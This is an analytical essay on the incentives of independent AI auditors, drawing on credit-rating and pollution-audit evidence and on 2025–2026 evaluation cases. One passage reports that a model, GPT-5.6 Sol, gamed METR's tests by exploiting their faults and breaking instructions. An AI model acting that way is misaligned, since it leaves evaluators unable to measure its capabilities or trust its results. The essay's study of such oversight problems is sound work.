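METR published an assessment of Anthropic within four weeks of the October agreement. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. The complaint has some force even though METR could publish without approval, because outsiders cannot check this judgement if the supporting details are secret. They must rely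 on METR's competence and its willingness to object to redactions it thinks unjustified.

The finding was awkward for Anthropic because faster progress, though it impresses investors, also worries people who fear that AI systems will soon be able to build their successors without human help. Its publication is modest evidence that the ban on vetoes works. The ban would face a harder test if an auditor found that one of Anthropic's safety claims was false.

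OpenAI's new assessors will take longer to report. Transluce's six weeks on site run into January 2027, and Apollo's four months would last until at least mid-March.

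## Does competition among auditors make their reports more honest?

So far, few evaluators compete to check the same claim. At Anthropic, no other evaluator has as much access as METR, and OpenAI has given its four assessors different jobs. If more auditors enter the market, they may expose each other's mistakes and improve their methods to win work. They may also become lenient to win work, because the developer chooses which one to hire.

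Bond-rating agencies have argued for decades about whether competition makes ratings more honest. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) quotes Raymond McDaniel of Moody's, who told US regulators in 2002 that new agencies had historically attracted borrowers by offering higher ratings. Moody's was one of two dominant agencies, so he had an interest in discouraging entry. Congress took the opposite view in 2006 and passed a law that clarified how new agencies could gain official recognition.

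### How honest auditors can produce a misleading report

Report shopping can mislead readers even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model's true safety score is 70 out of 100. Each auditor's score is right on average, but has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer commissions several reports and publishes only the highest score.

With two auditors, the higher score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the expected overstatement is half the expected gap. If X₁ and X₂ are the scores and σ is the standard deviation:

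Expected overstatement = ½ × E|X₁ − X₂| = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

The next table extends the calculation to more auditors. It also shows how often the model would reach a pass mark of 80, even though it should fail.

| Reports commissioned | Overstatement (standard deviations) | Average published score | Chance of reaching 80 | Standard error if readers average all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 16% | 10.0 |
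| 2 | 0.56 | 75.6 | 29% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 78.5 | 40% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81.6 | 58% | 4.5 |

With five auditors, the model is more likely to pass than to fail, although nobody has lied.

If the developer had to publish every report it commissioned, readers could average the scores, which would remove the bias from selective publication. The average would also be more accurate than any single report, because independent errors partly cancel out. Five audits should therefore leave readers much better informed than one, but when the developer publishes only the most favorable report, the extra audits make the published score more biased.

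Readers could correct for shopping without seeing every report if they knew how many there were. After five audits, they could subtract 11.6 points from the published score. The result would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, which is larger than the error from averaging all five reports but smaller than the error from relying on one auditor. A public register that listed each audit when it began would therefore help even if some reports stayed confidential.

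The example assumes that auditors make different errors. If they share test suites, they will make many of the same errors, and a developer gains less by choosing among them. If shared errors account for three-quarters of the variance in scores, the overstatement is half as large as in the example. But readers can't remove shared errors by averaging the reports.

### Who is fooled, and when?

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled honest raters of this kind to explain why credit ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers, the companies that sell bonds and other assets to investors, had been paying for their own ratings since the 1970s, apparently without much harm until the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp attribute the change to assets becoming more complex. Raters tend to agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little from asking for another opinion, but they disagree more about a complex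 one, which makes it worthwhile to shop for a better rating.

In the example, if the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 10, the best of five scores would be only 2.3 points too high. That might not justify paying for four extra audits. Claims about frontier models are likely to be among the more complex, particularly claims about misalignment, for which auditors have no agreed test.

Shopping also works only if some readers can be misled. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market with two kinds of investor. Sophisticated investors understand the raters' incentives, while trusting investors take published ratings at face value. Trusting investors might include pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how their investments perform. The issuer sees each rating before deciding whether to publish it, and pays only for those it publishes.

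Suppose half of all safety claims are true, and two honest auditors each independently reach the right conclusion 80% of the time. If both reports are favourable, the claim has a 94% chance of being true. If the auditors disagree, which happens 32% of the time, the chance is 50%. A developer with one favourable and one unfavourable report will publish only the favourable one. A customer who knows there were two audits will infer that the other report was unfavourable and put the chance at 50%, while a trusting customer will put it at 80%.

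A developer with only one auditor could hide a bad report but would have no good one to publish instead. For the same reason, Bolton and colleagues find that one truthful rater can serve a market better than two. When two raters disagree, issuers charge high prices that trusting investors will pay but sophisticated ones won't, and the information in the second rating is wasted.

The result depends on enough investors being trusting. If all investors are sophisticated, issuers don't shop for ratings. Two truthful raters are also better than a single rater that inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues find that the market would do better still if issuers had to buy ratings from both raters, because issuers could no longer shop and investors would have all the available information.

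### What can reputation restrain?

In the same model, a rater that knows an investment is bad will still recommend it if the fee exceeds the expected damage to the rater's reputation. That damage depends on the chance of being caught and on how much future profit the rater would then lose.

Competition can make lying more attractive by reducing the future profits an auditor would lose if caught. Suppose an auditor receives $3 million only if the developer publishes its report, and would lose $20 million in future profits if people discovered that it had hidden a problem. Lying is profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 15%. If rivals enter, cutting the fee to $2.4 million and the auditor's future profits to $10 million, that threshold rises to 24%, because the potential loss has fallen proportionally more than the fee.

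Competition may also strengthen an auditor's incentive to protect its reputation. If only one auditor can do the work, developers and readers may have to keep using it even after a scandal. A rival gives them an alternative, which makes the threat of losing business more credible. The effect of competition therefore depends on how many auditors there already are. Adding a second auditor may make the threat credible, while adding a fifth may mainly reduce what each has to lose.

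Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation during booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose bad ratings. They also expect raters to be more lenient with large or repeat clients, and such clients have similar power over auditors in frontier AI. A long period without an AI disaster could have a similar effect to a boom, since auditors would have little fear of being exposed.

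One remedy is to pay the rater before it reaches a conclusion. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a favorable one unless they must also disclose every rating they pay for. A rater that has already been paid also has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues want someone to oversee its methods. They warn that issuers may still ask agencies informally what rating to expect before commissioning one. A developer could similarly discuss a possible audit with several firms and hire the one that seems least worried.

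### What happened when Fitch grew

For years, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Their smaller rival, Fitch, then grew through mergers and new business. In a typical industry, its share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to its growth. They measured Fitch's share of about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006, and controlled for general trends over time and lasting differences between industries.

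Ratings from the two older agencies rose as Fitch's share grew. In one estimate, an increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share raised the average company's rating by 0.19 of a step, as if one company in five had moved from A− to A. With more controls for each company's finances, the increase was smaller, as if about one company in nine had moved up a step, and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, it was as if about one bond in 17 had moved up a step.

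The ratings also became less informative, explaining less of the difference in bond yields, the returns investors demanded for holding the bonds. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. These figures come from one version of the analysis, and only about 1% of the companies defaulted within three years, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact figures.

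Report shopping probably doesn't explain these results. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold to the public in the United States, even if the issuer refuses to pay, so issuers generally could not suppress an unwelcome rating. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that had given the agencies a reason to protect their reputations. Defaults are rare and may come many years after a rating, so the agencies faced little immediate punishment for lowering their standards.

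Fitch may instead have expanded most where something else was affecting ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share, and found that its expansion was unrelated to growth in an industry's borrowing or profits. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) later re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and ratings, so it would be unwise to treat the causal question as settled.

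The effect of competition may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. Ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained it, even though DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient. The paper also finds that greater pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings.

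Similar worries have returned in private credit, meaning loans made outside banks and public bond markets. *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) describes concern that a growing number of smaller rating agencies may be understating risk. These are critics' warnings, not measurements of the ratings' accuracy.

### When the new competitor was stricter

Insurers are also rated on their ability to pay claims. For decades, the agency A.M. Best dominated the US market for these ratings. S&P entered in the late 1980s. It fully rated 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and more than 250 by the end of the 1990s.

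Doherty and colleagues found that S&P entered the insurer ratings market by being stricter than the incumbent agency. When both agencies rated the same insurer in the same year, they agreed 57.7% of the time. S&P gave the lower rating in 38.3% of cases and the higher one in 4.0%.

This comparison could understate the difference, because stronger insurers were more likely to ask S&P for a rating. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer that asked had an estimated default probability 56% lower than the average insurer rated by Best. After adjusting for which insurers sought a second rating, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standards were 0.43 grades tougher than Best's on a four-grade scale. The analysis covered 13,353 yearly ratings from Best, 1,503 of which had a corresponding S&P rating. The estimate relies on matching the two agencies' scales partly by their verbal descriptions,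 but the main results held when the scales were matched in other ways.

S&P, a strict newcomer, could attract customers because Best's grades were broad. An insurer near the top of a grade received the same rating as a weaker one near the bottom, so it had a reason to pay S&P to show the difference. This follows the logic of Lizzeri's model, in which competition makes certifiers reveal more.

Best may also have responded to S&P's arrival by dividing its highest grade, A+, into A++ and A+ in 1992. Insurers in the new top grade had an average estimated default probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% for those in the new A+ grade. The change gave buyers more information, though Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that Best might have made it anyway.

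Insurers seem to have sought ratings partly because of their business customers. Brokers who served these customers often refused to recommend an insurer that Best had rated below A−, and insurers with more business customers were more likely to seek an S&P rating. Households had less reason to care about ratings because state funds partly protected them if an insurer failed.

### Why the results differ

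The rated company pays in both the bond and insurance markets, so payment alone cannot explain why competition had different effects. The table shows that the markets also differ in whether a company can escape a bad result and how likely errors are to come to light. It also includes analysts who forecast the performance of companies' shares. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found competition had positive effects on these analysts' work.

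| Market | Who pays | Can the assessed party escape a bad result? | How do errors come to light? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Borrower | Hardly, because the two older agencies publish anyway | Defaults, often years later | Higher, less informative ratings |
| Insurers' strength | Insurer | It can decline to seek a second rating | Insolvencies and public financial data | A stricter second rating |
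| Share forecasts | Investors, indirectly | Not by refusing to pay | Soon, because forecasts are short-term | Positive effects |

The effect of competition also depends on how much the buyer gains from a strict assessment. An insurer that already had a rating from Best gained little from another one unless it gave brokers new information. By contrast, a driver whose car has to pass an emissions test needs only one certificate and gets no reward for choosing a demanding inspector. Competition for that driver's business is likely to favour leniency, even if some inspectors would prefer to be strict.

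Doherty and colleagues point to two differences when comparing their results with those of Becker and Milbourn. Many bond investors had to hold bonds with certain ratings, so a generous rating was valuable even when it was not very informative. Adding a third agency may also have brought less benefit than adding a second.

### Which market will AI auditing resemble?

A careful AI developer could use a strict auditor the way stronger insurers used S&P. If every developer had passed a basic audit, a developer with better safeguards might volunteer for a tougher audit to distinguish itself. But customers would need to know that the second audit was tougher. Doherty and colleagues warn that ratings based on different standards can confuse buyers unless the standards are transparent. The AI Assurance Levels could help, because a developer could advertise an AAL-2 audit as more thorough than a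 competitor's AAL-1 audit.

A developer that only needs to say it has been audited, perhaps to meet the White House Accord, is more like the driver. If customers and officials treat every auditor's approval as equally good, new entrants will have a strong reason to offer the easiest audit.

Report shopping is also easier with short external tests than with embedded audits. A developer is unlikely to admit five embedded teams, show them all its confidential information and publish only one report. It could much more easily give five testing companies access to a model for a week and quote the most favourable result in its system card. With embedded audits, a developer can still shop for leniency beforehand by inviting an evaluator with a reputation for it.

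Publicly naming assessors in advance makes it harder to hide a bad report. OpenAI named its four assessors before they had finished their work, so readers will notice if one never reports. This partly substitutes for a public register, but readers have no equivalent list of the smaller tests that developers commission.

Competition should do the most to keep auditors honest where rivals can quickly expose mistakes, for example by breaking safeguards that an auditor has approved. A mistaken conclusion about a developer's internal monitoring could stay hidden for years because few competitors would have the access to check it. In that case, adding auditors would do little to keep reports honest unless the developer gave more than one of them access.

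No one appears to have measured whether competition makes AI evaluators stricter or more lenient. Researchers would need reports by different auditors on the same claims, like the ratings that S&P and Best gave the same insurers. METR and Redwood's exercise does not provide this because the two organisations worked together. Developers could start providing these reports by asking two auditors to review the same claim separately and agreeing in advance to publish both conclusions. The second audit would cost money, but readers would learn how often qualified auditors disagree, and therefore how much a developer could gain by choosing between them.

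## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. If someone else chose and paid the auditor, the developer would lose that option, though it could still withhold evidence or refuse access. The best evidence on how much this would help comes from a field experiment with factories in western India.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

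The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

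Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the regulator to run a two-year trial of a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have these audits. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, which differed from the usual one in four ways.

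| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever it has agreed with the auditor | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

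Rechecks typically took place ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges never audited these plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for business. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. Auditors and factories said that under the usual system a plant could buy an entire report for less than that, at 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

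Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors seldom claimed that a plant was very clean, presumably because a reading just below the limit attracted less attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

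The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore seems to have come from a change in the firms' behaviour rather than from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

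Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. AI audits could likewise become more honest without making models safer if developers faced no consequences for an adverse finding.

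### Which part of the reform mattered?

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depended on each other. If auditors had received more money without any checks, they could have kept it or passed some back to the plant. Random assignment would have achieved little at the old fee, which didn't cover the cost of taking samples. Rechecks would have been less effective if plants could still have rehired auditors with a reputation for leniency.

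The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, even though the plants in the new system were probably becoming cleaner. The researchers did not vary the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants in the usual system after a recheck there, perhaps because they realised that more rechecks could follow.

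For AI audits, this suggests that moving the payment to an independent fund may not be enough unless someone also checks the auditors' work.

### When investors pay for ratings

The history of bond ratings comes closer to testing the effect of payment alone. Investors used to pay the rating agencies. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

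The average increase in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a rating category, which reduced the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a higher rating, so the new source of income probably caused the increase. S&P's ratings may have been too strict before, so the increase does not show that they became less accurate.

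An agency that investors pay can also affect agencies that issuers pay. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, found that after Egan-Jones, which investors pay, began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in its credit risk. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite when Fitch, which issuers pay, gained market share.

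*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* (Li, 2025) found that managers also voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company. Egan-Jones presumably did not choose companies at random, so other changes at those companies may explain part of both results. Still, the results suggest that a single evaluator that took no money from developers could make others more careful, provided it had enough access to examine the same claims.

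But investor-paid ratings are not always better. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Fitch's ratings were less strict than Egan-Jones's and no more accurate.

Investors can also want a generous rating. Some have to set aside capital against risky bonds, so they benefit if a high-yielding bond has a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) presents evidence that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade such bonds. Similarly, a bank that has already decided to use an AI model could want a favourable audit to satisfy its own compliance department.

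### Where else could the money come from?

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on alternatives to this arrangement. They recommended no particular model for AI, but wanted to see progress towards one by the end of 2026. The table compares the main options.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Who picks the auditor | How far it could grow | Example or proposal |
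|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer | The developer | As far as developers want | Anthropic's payments to Faculty |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The evaluator chooses its projects, but the developer decides whether to admit it | Limited by a small number of large donors | METR |
| Free access and computing power, with no fee | The developer | The developer | Cheap for developers, but somebody else has to pay salaries | METR's free tokens |
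| Pooled industry fund | The member companies, if contributions are voluntary | The fund | In line with developers' spending | The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose |
| Compulsory levy | The government that imposes it | An industry body or an independent one | As far as the law allows | An option that Brundage and colleagues list |
| Public money | The government | The government | Limited by public budgets | Britain's AI Security Institute |
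| Insurers or customers | The insurer or customer | The insurer or customer | In line with demand for insurance or for AI in sensitive industries | Another option that Brundage and colleagues list; Egan-Jones in bond ratings |

Donors can be as hard to replace as clients. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs difficult benchmarks, relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A donor of that size has no obvious reason to want a lenient report about a particular developer, unless it has a stake in that developer. But it may lose interest in a subject, and the evaluator would then have to find other money quickly or shrink.

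A pooled fund would weaken the link between a developer's payment and its auditor's conclusions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in July 2025 would be $10 million to $50 million per company. Five contributions of $10 million would pay for 16 audits a year at $3 million each, the fee in the earlier market-size example. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and would rotate those working with any one company.

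Suppose five developers each need two audits a year at that price, and three auditors share the work. If a developer pays its auditor directly for both audits and drops it after an adverse finding, that auditor loses $6 million a year. Now suppose each developer instead pays $6 million a year into a fund that is divided equally among the auditors. If a developer leaves after an adverse finding, the fund shrinks by $6 million, but the auditor that made the finding loses only $2 million, as do the other two. Leaving would therefore punish that auditor less, and would probably be more public.

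Developers would still have some influence. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, as the Meridian Institute did at first for the AI Safety Fund. But they also want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to set up the fund and provide the first money. Those members could insist on favourable rules before paying. A compulsory levy would remove that bargaining power, though developers could still lobby the government that set the rate.

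Public money already supports the largest evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. However, a government that hopes to attract AI companies may be reluctant to embarrass one.

Insurers have a more direct reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Koivula and Tlaie cite a boiler explosion that killed someone at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV, part of what is now a global inspection business. Boiler owners could cover each other's losses, but an insurer whose policies exclude catastrophic AI harms has little reason to pay for an audit of them.

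Insurers and customers also have a reason to keep audits private, since publishing one would help competitors that had not paid for it. In the model in Bongaerts (2019), *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, such free-riding helps keep investor-paid ratings from dominating the market, even though they are more accurate. If AI audits stay private, they may protect the insurer without correcting the developer's public claims.

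### Is free access a form of payment?

METR refuses payment from developers, so it needs donations to hire people who might otherwise work for developers. Beth Barnes wrote in a forum post that METR needs such staff to judge developers' increasingly complex arguments about the safety of their models.

Barnes also acknowledged that METR has conflicting incentives. Several developers let METR use their models for free for research, even when it is not evaluating a particular model. Her post describes a looser donation rule than the one now on METR's website. It allowed gifts from developers' employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

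The free tokens are probably the smaller problem, because METR could use donations to buy time on public models, but it cannot buy access to unreleased models or internal records. Brundage and colleagues, including three METR employees, warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

Refusing fees is still worthwhile. If Anthropic shut METR out, METR could keep paying its staff to work on something else. A startup that lost its largest client might have to lay off staff.

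### Rules on shares and other conflicts

An auditor that takes no fees can still have a financial stake in the result. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier developers, and an adverse finding could lower the value of those shares. Former employees often cannot sell quickly because many of the companies are private. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few qualified auditors.

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a compromise in which the lead auditor should own no shares directly in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests, such as a fund that owns some. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. This is a weak safeguard, because a reader who learns that a team member owns $2 million of the developer's shares still cannot tell whether that affected the report.

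A developer can also own shares in an auditor, as with Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. A rule about the shares auditors own would not cover that conflict, but Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose any financial or advisory ties.

Brundage and colleagues say that audit firms should not depend on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If there were five frontier developers, an auditor that served all of them equally and had no other clients would still get 20% of its fees from each. They accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors may need other clients. A large consultancy could easily meet the limit even if its AI auditing unit depended heavily on one developer. METR would meet it too, because the limit counts only fees and not dependence on developers for access.

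Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to separate audits from consulting, and want staff to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. If a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee of the developer could do a narrow technical task but not lead the audit.

Some of these ideas already appear in AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, Brundage's institute AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and includes the principle that payment should not depend on the result. The Forum recommends the standard as a starting point for contracts with developers. This could help a small evaluator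 resist bad terms, since it could point out that its competitors had also asked for the terms in AEF-1. But evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and they have an interest in making them easy to meet.

### Would Gujarat's reform work with a handful of auditors?

Gujarat had more than enough auditors for random assignment. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms were working at the plants in the sample, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. If only two evaluators can do a particular job at a frontier AI developer, random assignment will give the developer its favourite half the time, and if only one can, random assignment is impossible. A fund that caught one of two auditors doing careless work would also have to either keep it or rely entirely on the other.

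Changing auditors is also harder in AI than in pollution auditing. A pollution auditor spends about a day on each visit, but an embedded evaluator may need weeks to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn about a client. Frequent rotation among a few evaluators would also soon give each of them the secrets of several competing developers.

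The rechecks in Gujarat worked because the colleges could measure the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods. A second AI auditor could fairly easily recheck a model's score on a hacking test, but it would be harder to recheck a judgement about whether the model is likely to deceive people, and two careful auditors might honestly disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could then encourage the first to guess what the second would say.

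Gujarat's factories were also legally required to submit audits, although each year around 30% of the plants in the sample did not. A fund can assign an auditor to a frontier developer, but it cannot make the developer admit that auditor unless the developer has agreed in advance or the law requires it.

The benefits might also be smaller than in Gujarat, where the reform corrected widespread false reporting. There is no comparable evidence that frontier AI evaluators invent results. They are more likely to miss problems because they lack access, or to find problems they cannot publish. Paying them from a fund would not solve either difficulty.

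Rechecks seem the easiest part to copy, because they don't require many auditors. Rechecking one in five of the ten audits in the earlier example would mean two extra audits a year, which at $1.8 million each would add 12% to the $30 million cost of the audits. Britain's AI Security Institute has the staff to do some rechecks, but it donates to METR, so someone else should probably recheck METR's audits.

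The full reform would be easiest to try on short external tests of public models, where developers have more testers to choose from. An independent body could assign the testers at random, pay them a flat fee and ask a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. Developers would not have to reveal more secrets than they do now. For embedded audits, the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 still let the developer choose the evaluator.

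## Have independent evaluators changed what developers claim?

Evaluators' work can correct a false claim only if the developer responds to it, no matter who pays the evaluators. In three of six cases from 2025 and 2026, developers visibly changed some of their evidence, methods or explanations after outsiders examined them. As far as outsiders can tell, no evaluator's report led a developer to reverse its main safety conclusion.

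An evaluator confirms a developer's claim if the evidence it gathers supports the claim. It qualifies the claim if the claim holds only under certain conditions or needs better evidence, and contradicts the claim if the evidence is against it. Some claims are not measurable because no available test can settle them.

### Two scores for one model

The quickest correction was to a capability claim. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. On the day of the launch, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published scores of 99.9% in one setup and 62.7% in the other (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

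The setups used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model retains. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model retains only the notes it selects. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none".

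Astra's scores of 99.9% and 62.7% are both accurate, but many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, since both came from that harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage made this mistake. Buntz (2026) had put the lower score first on launch day, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

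OpenAI also persuaded ARC Prize to change how it reports results, or at least argued for a change first. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness left Sol without access to its earlier reasoning and older moves. With two settings from OpenAI's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wanted higher scores, but its argument was fair because customers use its models with those settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels the two kinds of result separately.

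Other figures in the Astra announcement were not independently scored. A reporter at Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five of these figures within hours. The published hallucination rate, or how often Astra makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later, according to The Next Web, back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance.

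Such changes may be innocent. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what they changed when they revise a published figure. But two Stanford researchers found that Astra's system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders who saw the figure change could not tell which version was right.

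### When cheating breaks the test

In June, METR evaluated whether GPT-5.6 Sol was below the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, access to its raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about its safety.

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited faults in the tests or used strategies that the instructions ruled out. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

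| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. METR did not consider any of them robust.

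METR's tests could not measure Sol's time horizon, but METR still confirmed OpenAI's claim that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's staff would check its post only for confidential information, and that it changed no conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI did not visibly change its claim, and had no reason to, given METR's conclusion.

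### Right conclusion, weak evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have had a clearer effect on the developer's documents. In autumn 2025, METR (2025) read drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic provided in writing and in conversation. METR says this led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and its own review. Anthropic's final version alone does not show which claims were stronger in the drafts.

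METR dealt with this problem by assessing Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first as it stood on 11 February 2026 and then in a revised version that it received on 3 March (METR 2026). METR had the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

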